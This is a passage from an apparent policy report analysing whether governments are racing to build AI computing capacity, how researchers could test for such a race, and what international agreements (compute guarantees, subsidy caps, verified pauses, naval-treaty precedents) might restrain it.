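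Telling a race apart from ordinary investment runs into what Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the reflection problem. Manski compares it to watching a person and a mirror image move together, where observation alone can't show which one makes the other move. Members of a group may behave alike because they respond to each other's behaviour or because they face similar environments (Manski, 2006). An event that changes the environment for several states at once is a common shock.

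Testing whether states react to each other's building would not show whether they are building too much. In the illustrative model described earlier, each state built 14 units whatever its rival had, so the test would find no reaction, even though each state built four of those units because it wanted to be ahead.

### Do states respond to each other's spending?

The most direct test is to estimate a reaction function from past data. A researcher needs many years of data on each state's capacity, its rivals' capacity, and other influences on demand, such as income and electricity prices. The result is an average response, for example 0.3 gigawatts added for every gigawatt a rival adds. Economists have done this with military spending for decades, often starting from Richardson's equations, and they disagree about how strongly countries react.

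Collier and Hoeffler, in *Military expenditure*, found that countries reacted strongly to their neighbours' military spending in worldwide data for 1960–99. When one country raised its spending for reasons of its own, it and its neighbour responded to each other until spending in both had risen by more than twice the initial increase. With only two countries, each would have to answer an extra dollar of the other's spending with nearly 80 cents of its own to produce that result. Goldsmith, in *Arms racing in 'space'*, took account of location and distance and also found signs of arms racing, which were more robust than those in earlier studies.

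*Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures* (Yesilyurt and Elhorst, 2017) found a weaker response in 144 countries from 1993 to 2007. If the share of GDP that neighbours spent on their militaries rose by 10%, a country's own share rose by about 2.4% in the same year. Its own spending the year before mattered more, since a share 10% higher in one year went with a share about 6.3% higher in the next.

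The model includes a separate adjustment for each year, which accounts for anything that changes spending everywhere by the same proportion, and a statistical test rejected the version without it. A study of compute would need the same adjustment, since ChatGPT's release reached every government at once. But the adjustment can't account for a shock that affects only one region, such as the 2026 war in the Gulf, or one that affects rich states more than poor ones.

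Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2008), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, found no consistent pattern in how countries responded to their rivals' military spending. Of the 35 countries with identified rivals, eight clearly spent more when their rivals did, five clearly spent less, and 22 showed no clear response. Pakistan was among the five, even though India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs for which other researchers have repeatedly found an arms race. Countries tended, however, to spend more when their whole region did. Dunne and colleagues suggest they may have been copying their neighbours' latest equipment or facing the same regional threats, such as terrorism. An earlier study by two of the three researchers, using a different source of spending data, had found a significant response to rivals.

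The results also depend on whom a researcher counts as a neighbour. Yesilyurt and Elhorst compared eight possible maps of who responds to whom. With one source of spending data, the best-fitting map gave each country nine neighbours on average, and with another it gave each country 35. The choice would be even harder for compute, where distance matters less, since Britain's relevant rival could be France or the United States, or Britain might have no relevant rival.

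In *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, Dunne and Smith (2007) add that countries' reactions to each other are unlikely to stay constant over time, and that a study of only two countries will miss the wider strategic setting. For instance, Saudi Arabia may be reacting to the UAE while both react to the United States.

There is also too little data on compute. The CNAS index covers fewer than four years, and its totals mix plans with payments. Responses are also slow to appear. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 40 in South Korea. A data centre built in South Korea in response to a 2025 event might not be running until 2028 or later, so researchers should date a response by the decision to build.

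### Can an accident of policy reveal a reaction?

More data would not solve the reflection problem. Gibbons and Overman, in *Mostly Pointless Spatial Econometrics?*, show that three explanations produce almost the same pattern in the data. A state may respond to its neighbour's actions, it may respond to its neighbour's characteristics, such as wealth, or both states may be affected by a cause the researcher hasn't measured. Choosing the model that fits best therefore does little to show which explanation is true. They recommend looking for natural experiments, in which something changes one party's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the other.

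Finland's central government created a test of whether municipalities respond to each other's tax rates when it raised the minimum property tax rates, which forced some of them to charge more. Lyytikäinen, in *Tax competition among local governments*, found no evidence that their neighbours responded, although most earlier research in other countries had found that local tax rates move together. Lyytikäinen's later study, *Minimum Tax Rates and Tax Competition*, did find a response in taxes on business property, after another reform had given municipalities more reason to compete for it. Neighbours bidding for a data centre are also competing for business property.

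The American licensing system could provide natural experiments for testing whether states are racing for compute. One candidate is the licence exemption that the UAE received in July 2026 and Saudi Arabia did not. If Saudi Arabia then built faster, it might be reacting to the UAE's improved position. But this is a single case, and the war that helped the UAE win its approval also changed the risks for Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia might also build faster to persuade the United States that it deserves the same treatment, which would be a reaction to American policy more than to Emirati data centres.

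### What happens after a rival's announcement?

An event study compares what a state does shortly before and after its rival announces a project. It requires exact dates for the announcement and for the responding state's budget votes, tenders and chip orders. It also needs comparison states that had no reason to respond to the announcement, to show what would have happened without it.

The EU announced its gigafactories soon after the American Stargate project. That timing may help explain why the Commission spoke when it did, but it is very weak evidence that racing is why Europe might eventually buy 600,000 chips. The announcement came at an AI summit in Paris whose date had been set well in advance. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also released R1, a strong and cheap model, the day before Stargate, so European leaders had at least two pieces of news to respond to. Some 17 months then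 passed before the EU invited bids.

If a leak reveals a rival's plan months early, a government may respond before the announcement, and a simple before-and-after comparison will miss the response or even get the direction of influence wrong. A state can also respond by building less. If it gives up a site because its neighbour has already captured the market, a researcher who looks only for increases would record no reaction.

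### What do official documents reveal?

Governments sometimes write down why they are building. Speeches and published strategies are easy to collect, but ministers write them to win support, and a project's backers may invoke a rival because it helps them get money. Papers that officials wrote for each other, such as the 1903 British railway memo described earlier, are better evidence. Few governments have released such papers about compute, and the others may not do so for decades.

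The most useful detail is how officials chose a project's size. A target based on the needs of hospitals and universities suggests ordinary planning, while a target raised in response to a neighbour's increase suggests a race. Even an explicit comparison with other countries may have little effect, since Britain cancelled its largest supercomputer project only a year after a review that made one.

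Another approach is to measure fear directly. Walsh, Isomitdinov and Lee (2025), in *Military spending and the fear hypothesis*, used generative AI to score the external threats that countries face, based on how close potential adversaries are and how much they spend on their militaries. Researchers could score a state's worries about rival data centres in the same way. But if the score depends on the rival's capacity, the score and the state's own building could be correlated because a common shock raised both.

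### Does idle capacity show that a state has raced?

Even accurate utilisation figures can make deliberate spare capacity look like waste. A government may, for example, keep machines free in case a foreign supplier cuts it off. Accurate figures also require records of the chip time available and the chip time used, on a single definition. China's competing figures show that this is hard to get.

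Suppose a 100-megawatt site keeps 40 megawatts in reserve and offers the other 60 for sale. If customers use 70% of that, overall utilisation is 42%, close to the 36.8% reported for China's AI computing in 2025, even though the site is operating as its owner intended. A site in its first year will also look underused. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy assume that a 100-megawatt data centre takes a year to go from first operation to full capacity.

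Officials could call any empty data hall a reserve. A real reserve should have a stated size and purpose before construction begins, and a list of the services that would move onto it in an emergency. The operator should also have practised moving them. Without such evidence, a claim that idle chips are a reserve deserves little weight.

High utilisation doesn't rule out a race either. Two states could run every chip around the clock to train nearly identical models, each hoping to beat the other. In a pure contest, all of that spending would still exceed the joint optimum.

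### Would the project make sense without a rival?

Appraising an investment starts with its expected costs and revenue. The Carnegie Endowment's 2026 model estimates these for a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. It combines the costs of construction, chips, electricity, staff and taxes with the time the site takes to open and the revenue it earns.

| Input | Assumption |
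|---|---|
| Price of computing | $10 an hour for a GB200, a recent Nvidia chip, falling as newer chips appear |
| Utilisation | 70% |
| Discount rate | About 6% a year, after inflation |
| Chip replacement | Every four years |
| Period covered | 12 years, plus a final value of eight times average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation |
| Revenue | The same in every country |

On these assumptions, an American site is worth about $10 billion over its life, after costs. A one-year delay reduces this value by $543 million, mostly because revenue that arrives later is worth less today. A moderate tariff on servers reduces it by $172 million. The delay figures are rough because the model counts cash flows a year at a time. A six-month delay reduces the value by $353 million, well over half the loss from a one-year delay.

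The delay figure implies that an investor with no rival in mind should be willing to pay up to about $540 million to open a 100-megawatt American site a year sooner. A developer that spends an extra $300 million on temporary gas turbines to gain that year could therefore be acting as an ordinary investor, but a government that spends an extra $900 million to do so must have another motive.

The model can also be used to test whether a state that keeps building after bad news must be racing. In its baseline, which leaves out the 2026 war, a site in the UAE is worth 3.5% more than an American one. If a long war delayed construction by a year, raised building costs (excluding computing equipment) by 20% and made insurance more expensive, the Emirati site would be worth 7.8% less than the American one. It would still be very profitable on the model's assumptions, so Abu Dhabi's decision to keep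 building after the Iranian attacks is not in itself a sign of racing.

It is harder to derive a no-rival benchmark from this model, meaning the capacity a state would choose if it didn't care about being ahead. The model values one site at a given price and assumes customers will use 70% of it. If the first site is worth $10 billion, so is the tenth, and almost any amount of building would pass as ordinary investment. A benchmark therefore also needs an estimate of how demand for additional capacity falls as more is built.

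Suppose, with invented figures, that a state's first 100 megawatts would be worth $2 billion after costs, the second 100 would be worth $0.5 billion, and the third would lose $0.6 billion for lack of customers. Protection against being cut off adds $0.2 billion to each. The benchmark for ordinary investment is then 200 megawatts, because the third 100 would still lose $0.4 billion. If the state builds 300 megawatts anyway, rivalry could explain the loss, but so could prestige or a bad forecast.

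The benchmark should exclude only the value of being ahead and still count the rival's data centres as competitors for customers. Removing those data centres would shift their customers to the state under study, which could make the benchmark larger than what that state actually built.

Revenue is the weakest input. In the Carnegie model, a 5% rise in revenue raises the value of a site by about 8.5%, or roughly $850 million, which is more than the cost of a year's delay. At 30% utilisation instead of 70%, revenue would be less than half what the model assumes. The $10 price comes from the rental market in May 2026, when companies and governments were already competing for scarce chips, so a benchmark based on it counts demand from the race as ordinary demand. The assumption of equal revenue everywhere is also approximate, since Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy found rental prices 23%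 higher in South Korea.

### What can simulations and war games add?

*AI Sovereignty*, from June 2026, builds a system-dynamics model, which represents a situation as quantities that affect each other over time, often with delays. The model starts with the chips, electricity and water that a single server cabinet needs, then adds cabinets into data centres and data centres into a national total. Besides the delayed investment described earlier, it includes a loop in which a state that feels threatened by an adversary's AI expands its own, while the adversary may try to damage that state's data centres or their supplies.

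So far the model consists of diagrams and hypothetical curves, and the simulation is future work. The model also assumes that AI will become an instrument of national power and lead to strategic competition, so it can't test whether states are racing. It can suggest where a reaction to a rival might go unnoticed. A state may have ordered chips in response to a rival but have no running capacity because it lacks electricity or water.

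Another method is agent-based simulation, in which many simulated governments each follow their own rules and interact. A researcher might create 50 governments that order more chips when models improve, then run a second version in which they also respond to their neighbours. If only the second version reproduces the real pattern, with orders spreading from neighbour to neighbour, that is some evidence that real governments react to each other. If both versions reproduce it, the simulation doesn't help distinguish a race from ordinary investment. The researcher also chooses the rules, and with enough adjustable rules could fit almost any history.

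In war games, people play the part of governments, so the organisers can run a controlled experiment that isn't possible with real governments. They could give every team the same news about better chips, but tell only half of them, chosen at random, about a rival's new campus. A difference in spending between the two halves would then come from the news about the rival. But players spend imaginary money over an afternoon, and the national security setting encourages them to see others as rivals. The result applies to real compute spending only if officials with real budgets, lenders and voters would behave the same way.

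### A worked test with invented figures

Suppose states A and B are rivals. At the start of year 2, B announces a large campus and places its orders. That same year, much better chips go on sale. A researcher finds three comparison states of similar size that have the same access to chips but no rivalry with A or B. All the figures are invented.

| New capacity ordered | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
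|---|---|---|---|
| State B | 100 MW | 300 MW | +200 MW |
| State A | 100 MW | 220 MW | +120 MW |
| Comparison states, average | 100 MW | 190 MW | +90 MW |

A researcher who looks only at the two rivals sees what looks like a serious race. A added 120 megawatts after B added 200, an apparent response of 0.6 megawatts for each megawatt B added. If B reacts to A just as strongly, then for every further 100 megawatts that B orders for its own reasons, B will end up adding about 156 and A about 94.

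The comparison states change the conclusion because they added 90 megawatts on average without a rival to respond to. The new chips therefore probably explain about 90 of the 120 megawatts A added. That leaves 30 megawatts as A's response to B, or 0.15 megawatts for each megawatt B added. At that rate, if B built another 100 megawatts, the two states' responses to each other would bring B's increase to about 102 megawatts and A's to only about 15.

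Even the smaller response is uncertain. Suppose the three comparison states added 60, 90 and 120 megawatts. A's response to B was 0.3 if A is most like the first state, and zero if A is most like the third. The estimate will also be too low if the comparison states were responding to B's campus.

A common shock can also hide a race. If year 2 had brought a chip shortage, the comparison states might have cut their orders by 50 megawatts while A raised its own by 20. Looking at the two rivals alone would suggest a response of 0.1. Measured against the comparison states, A's orders would be 70 megawatts higher than expected, a response of 0.35.

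A's own records could narrow the range in the original example. If its cabinet approved 100 of the extra 120 megawatts before anyone there knew of B's plans, B's campus can account for at most 20 megawatts.

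## What could states agree on, and would it last?

An agreement can slow a compute race only if it addresses the states' reasons for building. A treaty with a neighbour doesn't help a government that fears losing access to American chips, and two neighbours bidding for the same data centre don't need weapons inspections.

| Reason for building | Possible agreement | Who has to agree | What outsiders could check | Who could gain by cheating |
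|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being cut off | Guaranteed access to foreign compute | The supplier state and its customers | Whether chips and services keep arriving | The supplier, during a dispute |
| Each state wanting its own site | Shared facilities | The states that pay | Payments and computing time | The host, in an emergency |
| Bidding for data centres | Limits on subsidies | Every state that could win the site | Budgets and tax laws, but not every cheap loan | A host that offers a hidden discount |
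| Military and safety rivalry | Limits on capacity or its use | The United States, China and other states that host many chips | Buildings and power from outside, use only from inside | A state that advances in secret |

### Could a promise replace a data centre?

In the earlier insurance example, a domestic site was worth $250 million a year to a government that faced a 5% yearly chance of losing foreign AI services. A supplier's guarantee that cut the chance to 2% would reduce the site's value to $100 million a year, and the government could save its money. CNAS (2025) recommended that Washington take a related approach and help other countries get useful AI applications so that they want less frontier compute of their own.

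The supplier would be most tempted to break its promise in exactly the disputes that worry its customers, so a guarantee is worth more if the supplier would lose a lot by breaking it. For example, the customer might hold a large deposit from the supplier, or have the right to take over the supplier's data centres on the customer's territory.

The United States has offered little of this kind, even to its close allies. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, all American, under the Genesis Mission. Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, got no equivalent way to use the programme's computing power, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks.

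### Who controls a shared data centre?

Brookings has proposed that middle powers pool whatever requires large scale while each country keeps control of how it uses AI. Members would also make binding commitments to buy from one another, so a shared facility would have customers from the start.

Pooling compute saves money only if the members trust the host. Suppose five states each need 20 megawatts in an emergency and build one 100-megawatt site together. In a crisis that affects all five, the host could keep the whole site for itself. If the other four expect this, each will build 20 megawatts at home as well, and the group will end up with 180 megawatts instead of 100. Splitting the shared capacity between two hosts would help, because each would then depend on the other. EuroHPC shows that European governments will pay for shared machines, if slowly, but its members' willingness to share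 them has not yet been tested in an emergency.

### Can states stop outbidding each other?

Suppose a data centre would bring its host $800 million in taxes and other benefits. Two equally attractive neighbours could bid their tax breaks up to nearly that amount, leaving the winner with almost nothing. If they agreed to cap tax breaks at $200 million, the winner would keep $600 million. But either could then win the site by quietly adding a $50 million discount on electricity, so the agreement would have to cover power prices, land and loans as well as taxes.

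Some of these subsidies are probably unnecessary. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue that subsidising electricity for data centres is likely to waste money, because the projects are profitable enough without it. They estimate that India's 20-year tax holiday could save the owner of an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. A ceiling on such offers would mostly save governments money at companies' expense. It would not stop much building, and companies could take their projects to any suitable country outside the agreement.

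Steel is the closest precedent. By the mid-2010s, partly because of government support, the world's mills could make far more steel than customers wanted. China produced about half of the world's steel. In 2016 the G20 countries called for a Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity, in which 33 members, including China, compared their capacity and subsidies. The forum could recommend cuts but couldn't penalise anyone. China closed many mills under its own plan, then refused to extend the forum's mandate when it expired in 2019. Most other members carried on without China, and excess capacity later grew again.

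The European Community had more success in the 1980s. The European Commission set compulsory production quotas for steelmakers and allowed governments to subsidise them only in return for cuts in capacity. It could do this because the member states had given it authority over their steel industries. No international body has that kind of authority over compute. Even China's central government, which has full authority over local governments, has struggled to stop them building data centres.

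Computing capacity should be easier to cut than steel capacity in one respect, because the surplus shrinks by itself if nobody replaces the chips. A steel mill can run for 40 years, so governments had to close plants and put people out of work. But the steel talks began when the glut was obvious and prices had collapsed. In late 2026 good chips are scarce, and few governments think they have too many.

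### How long could a pause last?

Limits on military or frontier AI face a harder problem, because a state that cheats might gain a decisive lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding compute. The agreement therefore restricts how they use compute, but not how much they build.

One country starts six months behind the other. If it cheats during a pause while the leader makes no progress, it catches up partly by copying, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, and partly through its own research. Copying slows as the gap narrows, so a country that starts cheating when the pause begins takes 12 months to catch up.

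The time a secret programme needs to catch up shrinks as the pause goes on. In the example, compute doubles every six months and quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so a country's capacity for research doubles every year. A programme that begins a year into the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that begins after two years needs 5.7. The leader therefore has less time to discover the programme and restart its own, even though neither side has visibly done anything.

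The table gives one country's payoff, which is the same for both.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does find out, it restarts and both get 1.0. A 32% chance of discovery lowers the expected payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as for keeping the agreement, so Gan's monitors could deter cheating even if they missed about two in three attempts.

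As the time to catch up shrinks, monitors have to work harder to keep the chance of discovery at 32%. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will not accept monitoring that uses up more than that gain.

| Months into the pause | Time needed to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
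| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when catching up takes about 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay.

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, a country that started cheating would have only about four months left in the planned 36-month pause, too little time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

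### What do these numbers rest on?

Gan invented the payoffs and says there is no evidence to guide the choice of the two main values behind them. National survival is worth 1 and control over advanced AI is worth 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 90% of 3 (1 for survival and 2 for its share of control), minus 0.2, or 2.5.

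The result is sensitive to several other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Growing compute also speeds up cheating by the leader | 12.4 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, with no copying | Never holds |

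The last row suggests that an agreement would become harder to reach as China caught up. Even then, the two countries could at least start a pause if monitoring cost half as much.

The 18.9 months also depend on a more basic assumption, that a country wins by passing its paused rival. This holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it to disable its rival's programme. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after restarting.

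A greater danger does not always make the agreement stronger, either. The payoffs are based on milder risks than the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model, in which full-speed development by one country has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather let a cheat win than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. If the 75% is lowered to 25%, countries fear a race less and will pay less for monitoring, and the agreement lasts only days.

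These results are too fragile to predict how long a real treaty would last. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it gives a reason to limit the building of compute as well as its use. If compute stopped growing, a secret programme would need as long to catch up in the third year as in the first. Gan treats the growth of compute as given and doesn't examine a freeze. A freeze would also deprive hospitals and ordinary businesses of capacity that poses no threat.

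### Would inspectors learn too much?

Gan's monitoring uses up resources but exposes no secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the exposure of secrets is the main obstacle to arms control. They reason that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could remove it by letting inspectors go anywhere. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

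But inspectors also see things that would help in a war. So a deal needs enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War even when it no longer had the banned weapons, because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow its government.

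If, in Gan's example, each country also loses 0.5 in secrets by accepting inspectors, whatever happens afterwards, only 1.0 of the 1.5 gain is left to cover monitoring. The agreement then lasts a little under six months instead of 18.9.

How much inspectors would learn about compute depends on what the treaty limits. Outsiders can see large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment without entering a site, so a cap on capacity might need little access. Limits on how compute is used need much more. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a rule that the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. To confirm that a run stayed below that size, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are training. From the same information, monitors could also learn how fast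 the country can mobilise its compute, which sites do secret work and how its best laboratory trains a model.

Chips that produce cryptographic proof of how their owners have used them might solve part of this problem. In six limited tasks, researchers have reduced how much such checks reveal, but Daley notes that this doesn't show the checks would work against a hostile state. As AI improves, a system that is good at spotting a banned training run may be just as good at working out military secrets from the same records.

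Politics can make verification harder to agree on. In 1963 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects similar arguments over compute, in which a government that fears spying restricts inspectors' access, opponents of the treaty in the other country call the remaining doubt unacceptable, and meeting their demands requires still more access.

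Daley's declaration rule requires less of states than a cap or a pause, because they can keep developing AI as long as they warn each other. Warnings would help most in a trust game, where a state races mainly because it isn't sure what its rival is doing. A state that expects a small lead to become permanent has no reason to give warning. The rule would also need the cooperation of other countries with many chips, and a banned run would have to be detected before it finished, because afterwards the state could copy the model.

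### What happened after the Washington Naval Treaty?

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their largest warships. For every five tons allowed to Britain and to the United States, Japan could have three, and France and Italy 1.75 each, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1991). The treaty also limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and banned building new ones for ten years. Coe and Vaynman find that this was the most successful attempt to limit arms between the world wars because spies could check compliance. Wider limits would have needed inspections, which France demanded and Britain resisted for fear of revealing its military weaknesses.

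The Washington Naval Treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines to 10,000 tons each but set no limit on how many a navy could have (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Washington Naval Treaty*). Several navies then built many cruisers, though the U.S. Naval Institute (1931) described the United States as "conspicuous by its abstention".

The London treaty of 1930 finally closed the gap. The Americans wanted a few heavily armed cruisers, the British wanted many lightly armed ones, and the Japanese wanted many heavily armed ones. The negotiators divided cruisers into heavy and light classes and limited each separately, according to EBSCO. In 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired in 1936.

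The treaty still had value after navies moved to cruisers. If each of two navies saves $10 billion on battleships and spends $4 billion of it on extra cruisers, each still saves $6 billion. But there are more ways around a limit on compute than there were around a limit on warships. A cap on the number of chips would encourage states to buy more powerful ones, and a cap on electricity would encourage them to buy more efficient ones. A limit on training runs wouldn't cover gains from running a model for longer on each answer. Better algorithms could also let a developer build a more capable model without exceeding the limit, so the parties would have to revise it often.

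States would also have to agree on how to divide the quotas, which would be another obstacle. In 1922, Japan accepted three tons of warships for every five that the United States had. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. By that estimate, a freeze at present shares would give China about 0.7 units for every five American ones, which Beijing would have little reason to accept. The United States would be just as unlikely to accept equal shares. The American government would also have to bind private companies by law, whereas in 1922 it was limiting its own navy.

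### Would a coalition of democracies calm the race?

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy propose a loose American-led coalition in which Canada might contribute hydroelectric power, Australia solar power and Norway capital. Members would approve each other's investments faster, share safety research and perhaps get easier access to American chips. The aim is to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states, not to speed up building worldwide.

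Chip access would reassure members that fear being cut off, so they might build less to protect themselves. But any reduction in duplication would be a side effect, because the proposal doesn't specify which member should build what and calls for each of them to compete harder for data centres by issuing permits faster.

A coalition can also redirect rivalry instead of reducing it. Suppose there are three identical states. As in the earlier model, each builds 10 units of compute for its own use and 4 more because it wants to be ahead of the average of the other two. The numbers are again invented, and the example leaves out benefits that cross borders.

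| | A and B each build | C builds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | 14 | 14 | 42 |
| A and B choose together and count the harm they do each other | 12 | 14 | 38 |
| A and B care only about staying ahead of C | 14 | 14 | 42 |
| The same, and C becomes more anxious about its position | 14 | 16 | 44 |

The proposal is closest to the third row, since members are meant to treat each other's capacity as a shared strength and measure themselves against outsiders. The situation in the last row is a real risk if easier chip exports to members come with tighter controls on everyone else.

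The case for the coalition is that a close race tempts everyone to cut corners on safety, while a clear lead gives democracies time to be careful. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy add that authoritarian governments hide their failures, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl, which makes accidents with powerful AI more likely. But a lead reduces the danger only if the leader slows down, and the proposal doesn't commit members to doing so. China might also take more risks to catch up as the gap grows.

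The coalition would also depend heavily on Washington. The proposal's model for preferential chip exports is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the next administration abandoned within four months. A version negotiated with allies, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy suggest, might last longer.

### What are governments discussing in late 2026?

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

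- People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would limit how much compute a state builds. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

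China has started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement, as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

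WAICO's goals include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). If it delivered that access, some members would have less reason to build their own computing capacity, though they might come to depend on China instead of the United States. But *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, as published by Digital Watch, calls for faster construction of computing power and data centres around the world.

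Neither initiative would therefore restrain a compute race directly. The Manchester Compact might still help with verification, because independent checks on developers would give governments practice in allowing outside inspection without disclosing everything. Daley recommends testing monitoring methods jointly before states settle on their negotiating positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, and it took two decades. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter testing cycles, which could begin with unofficial exercises among laboratories, chipmakers and cloud companies.
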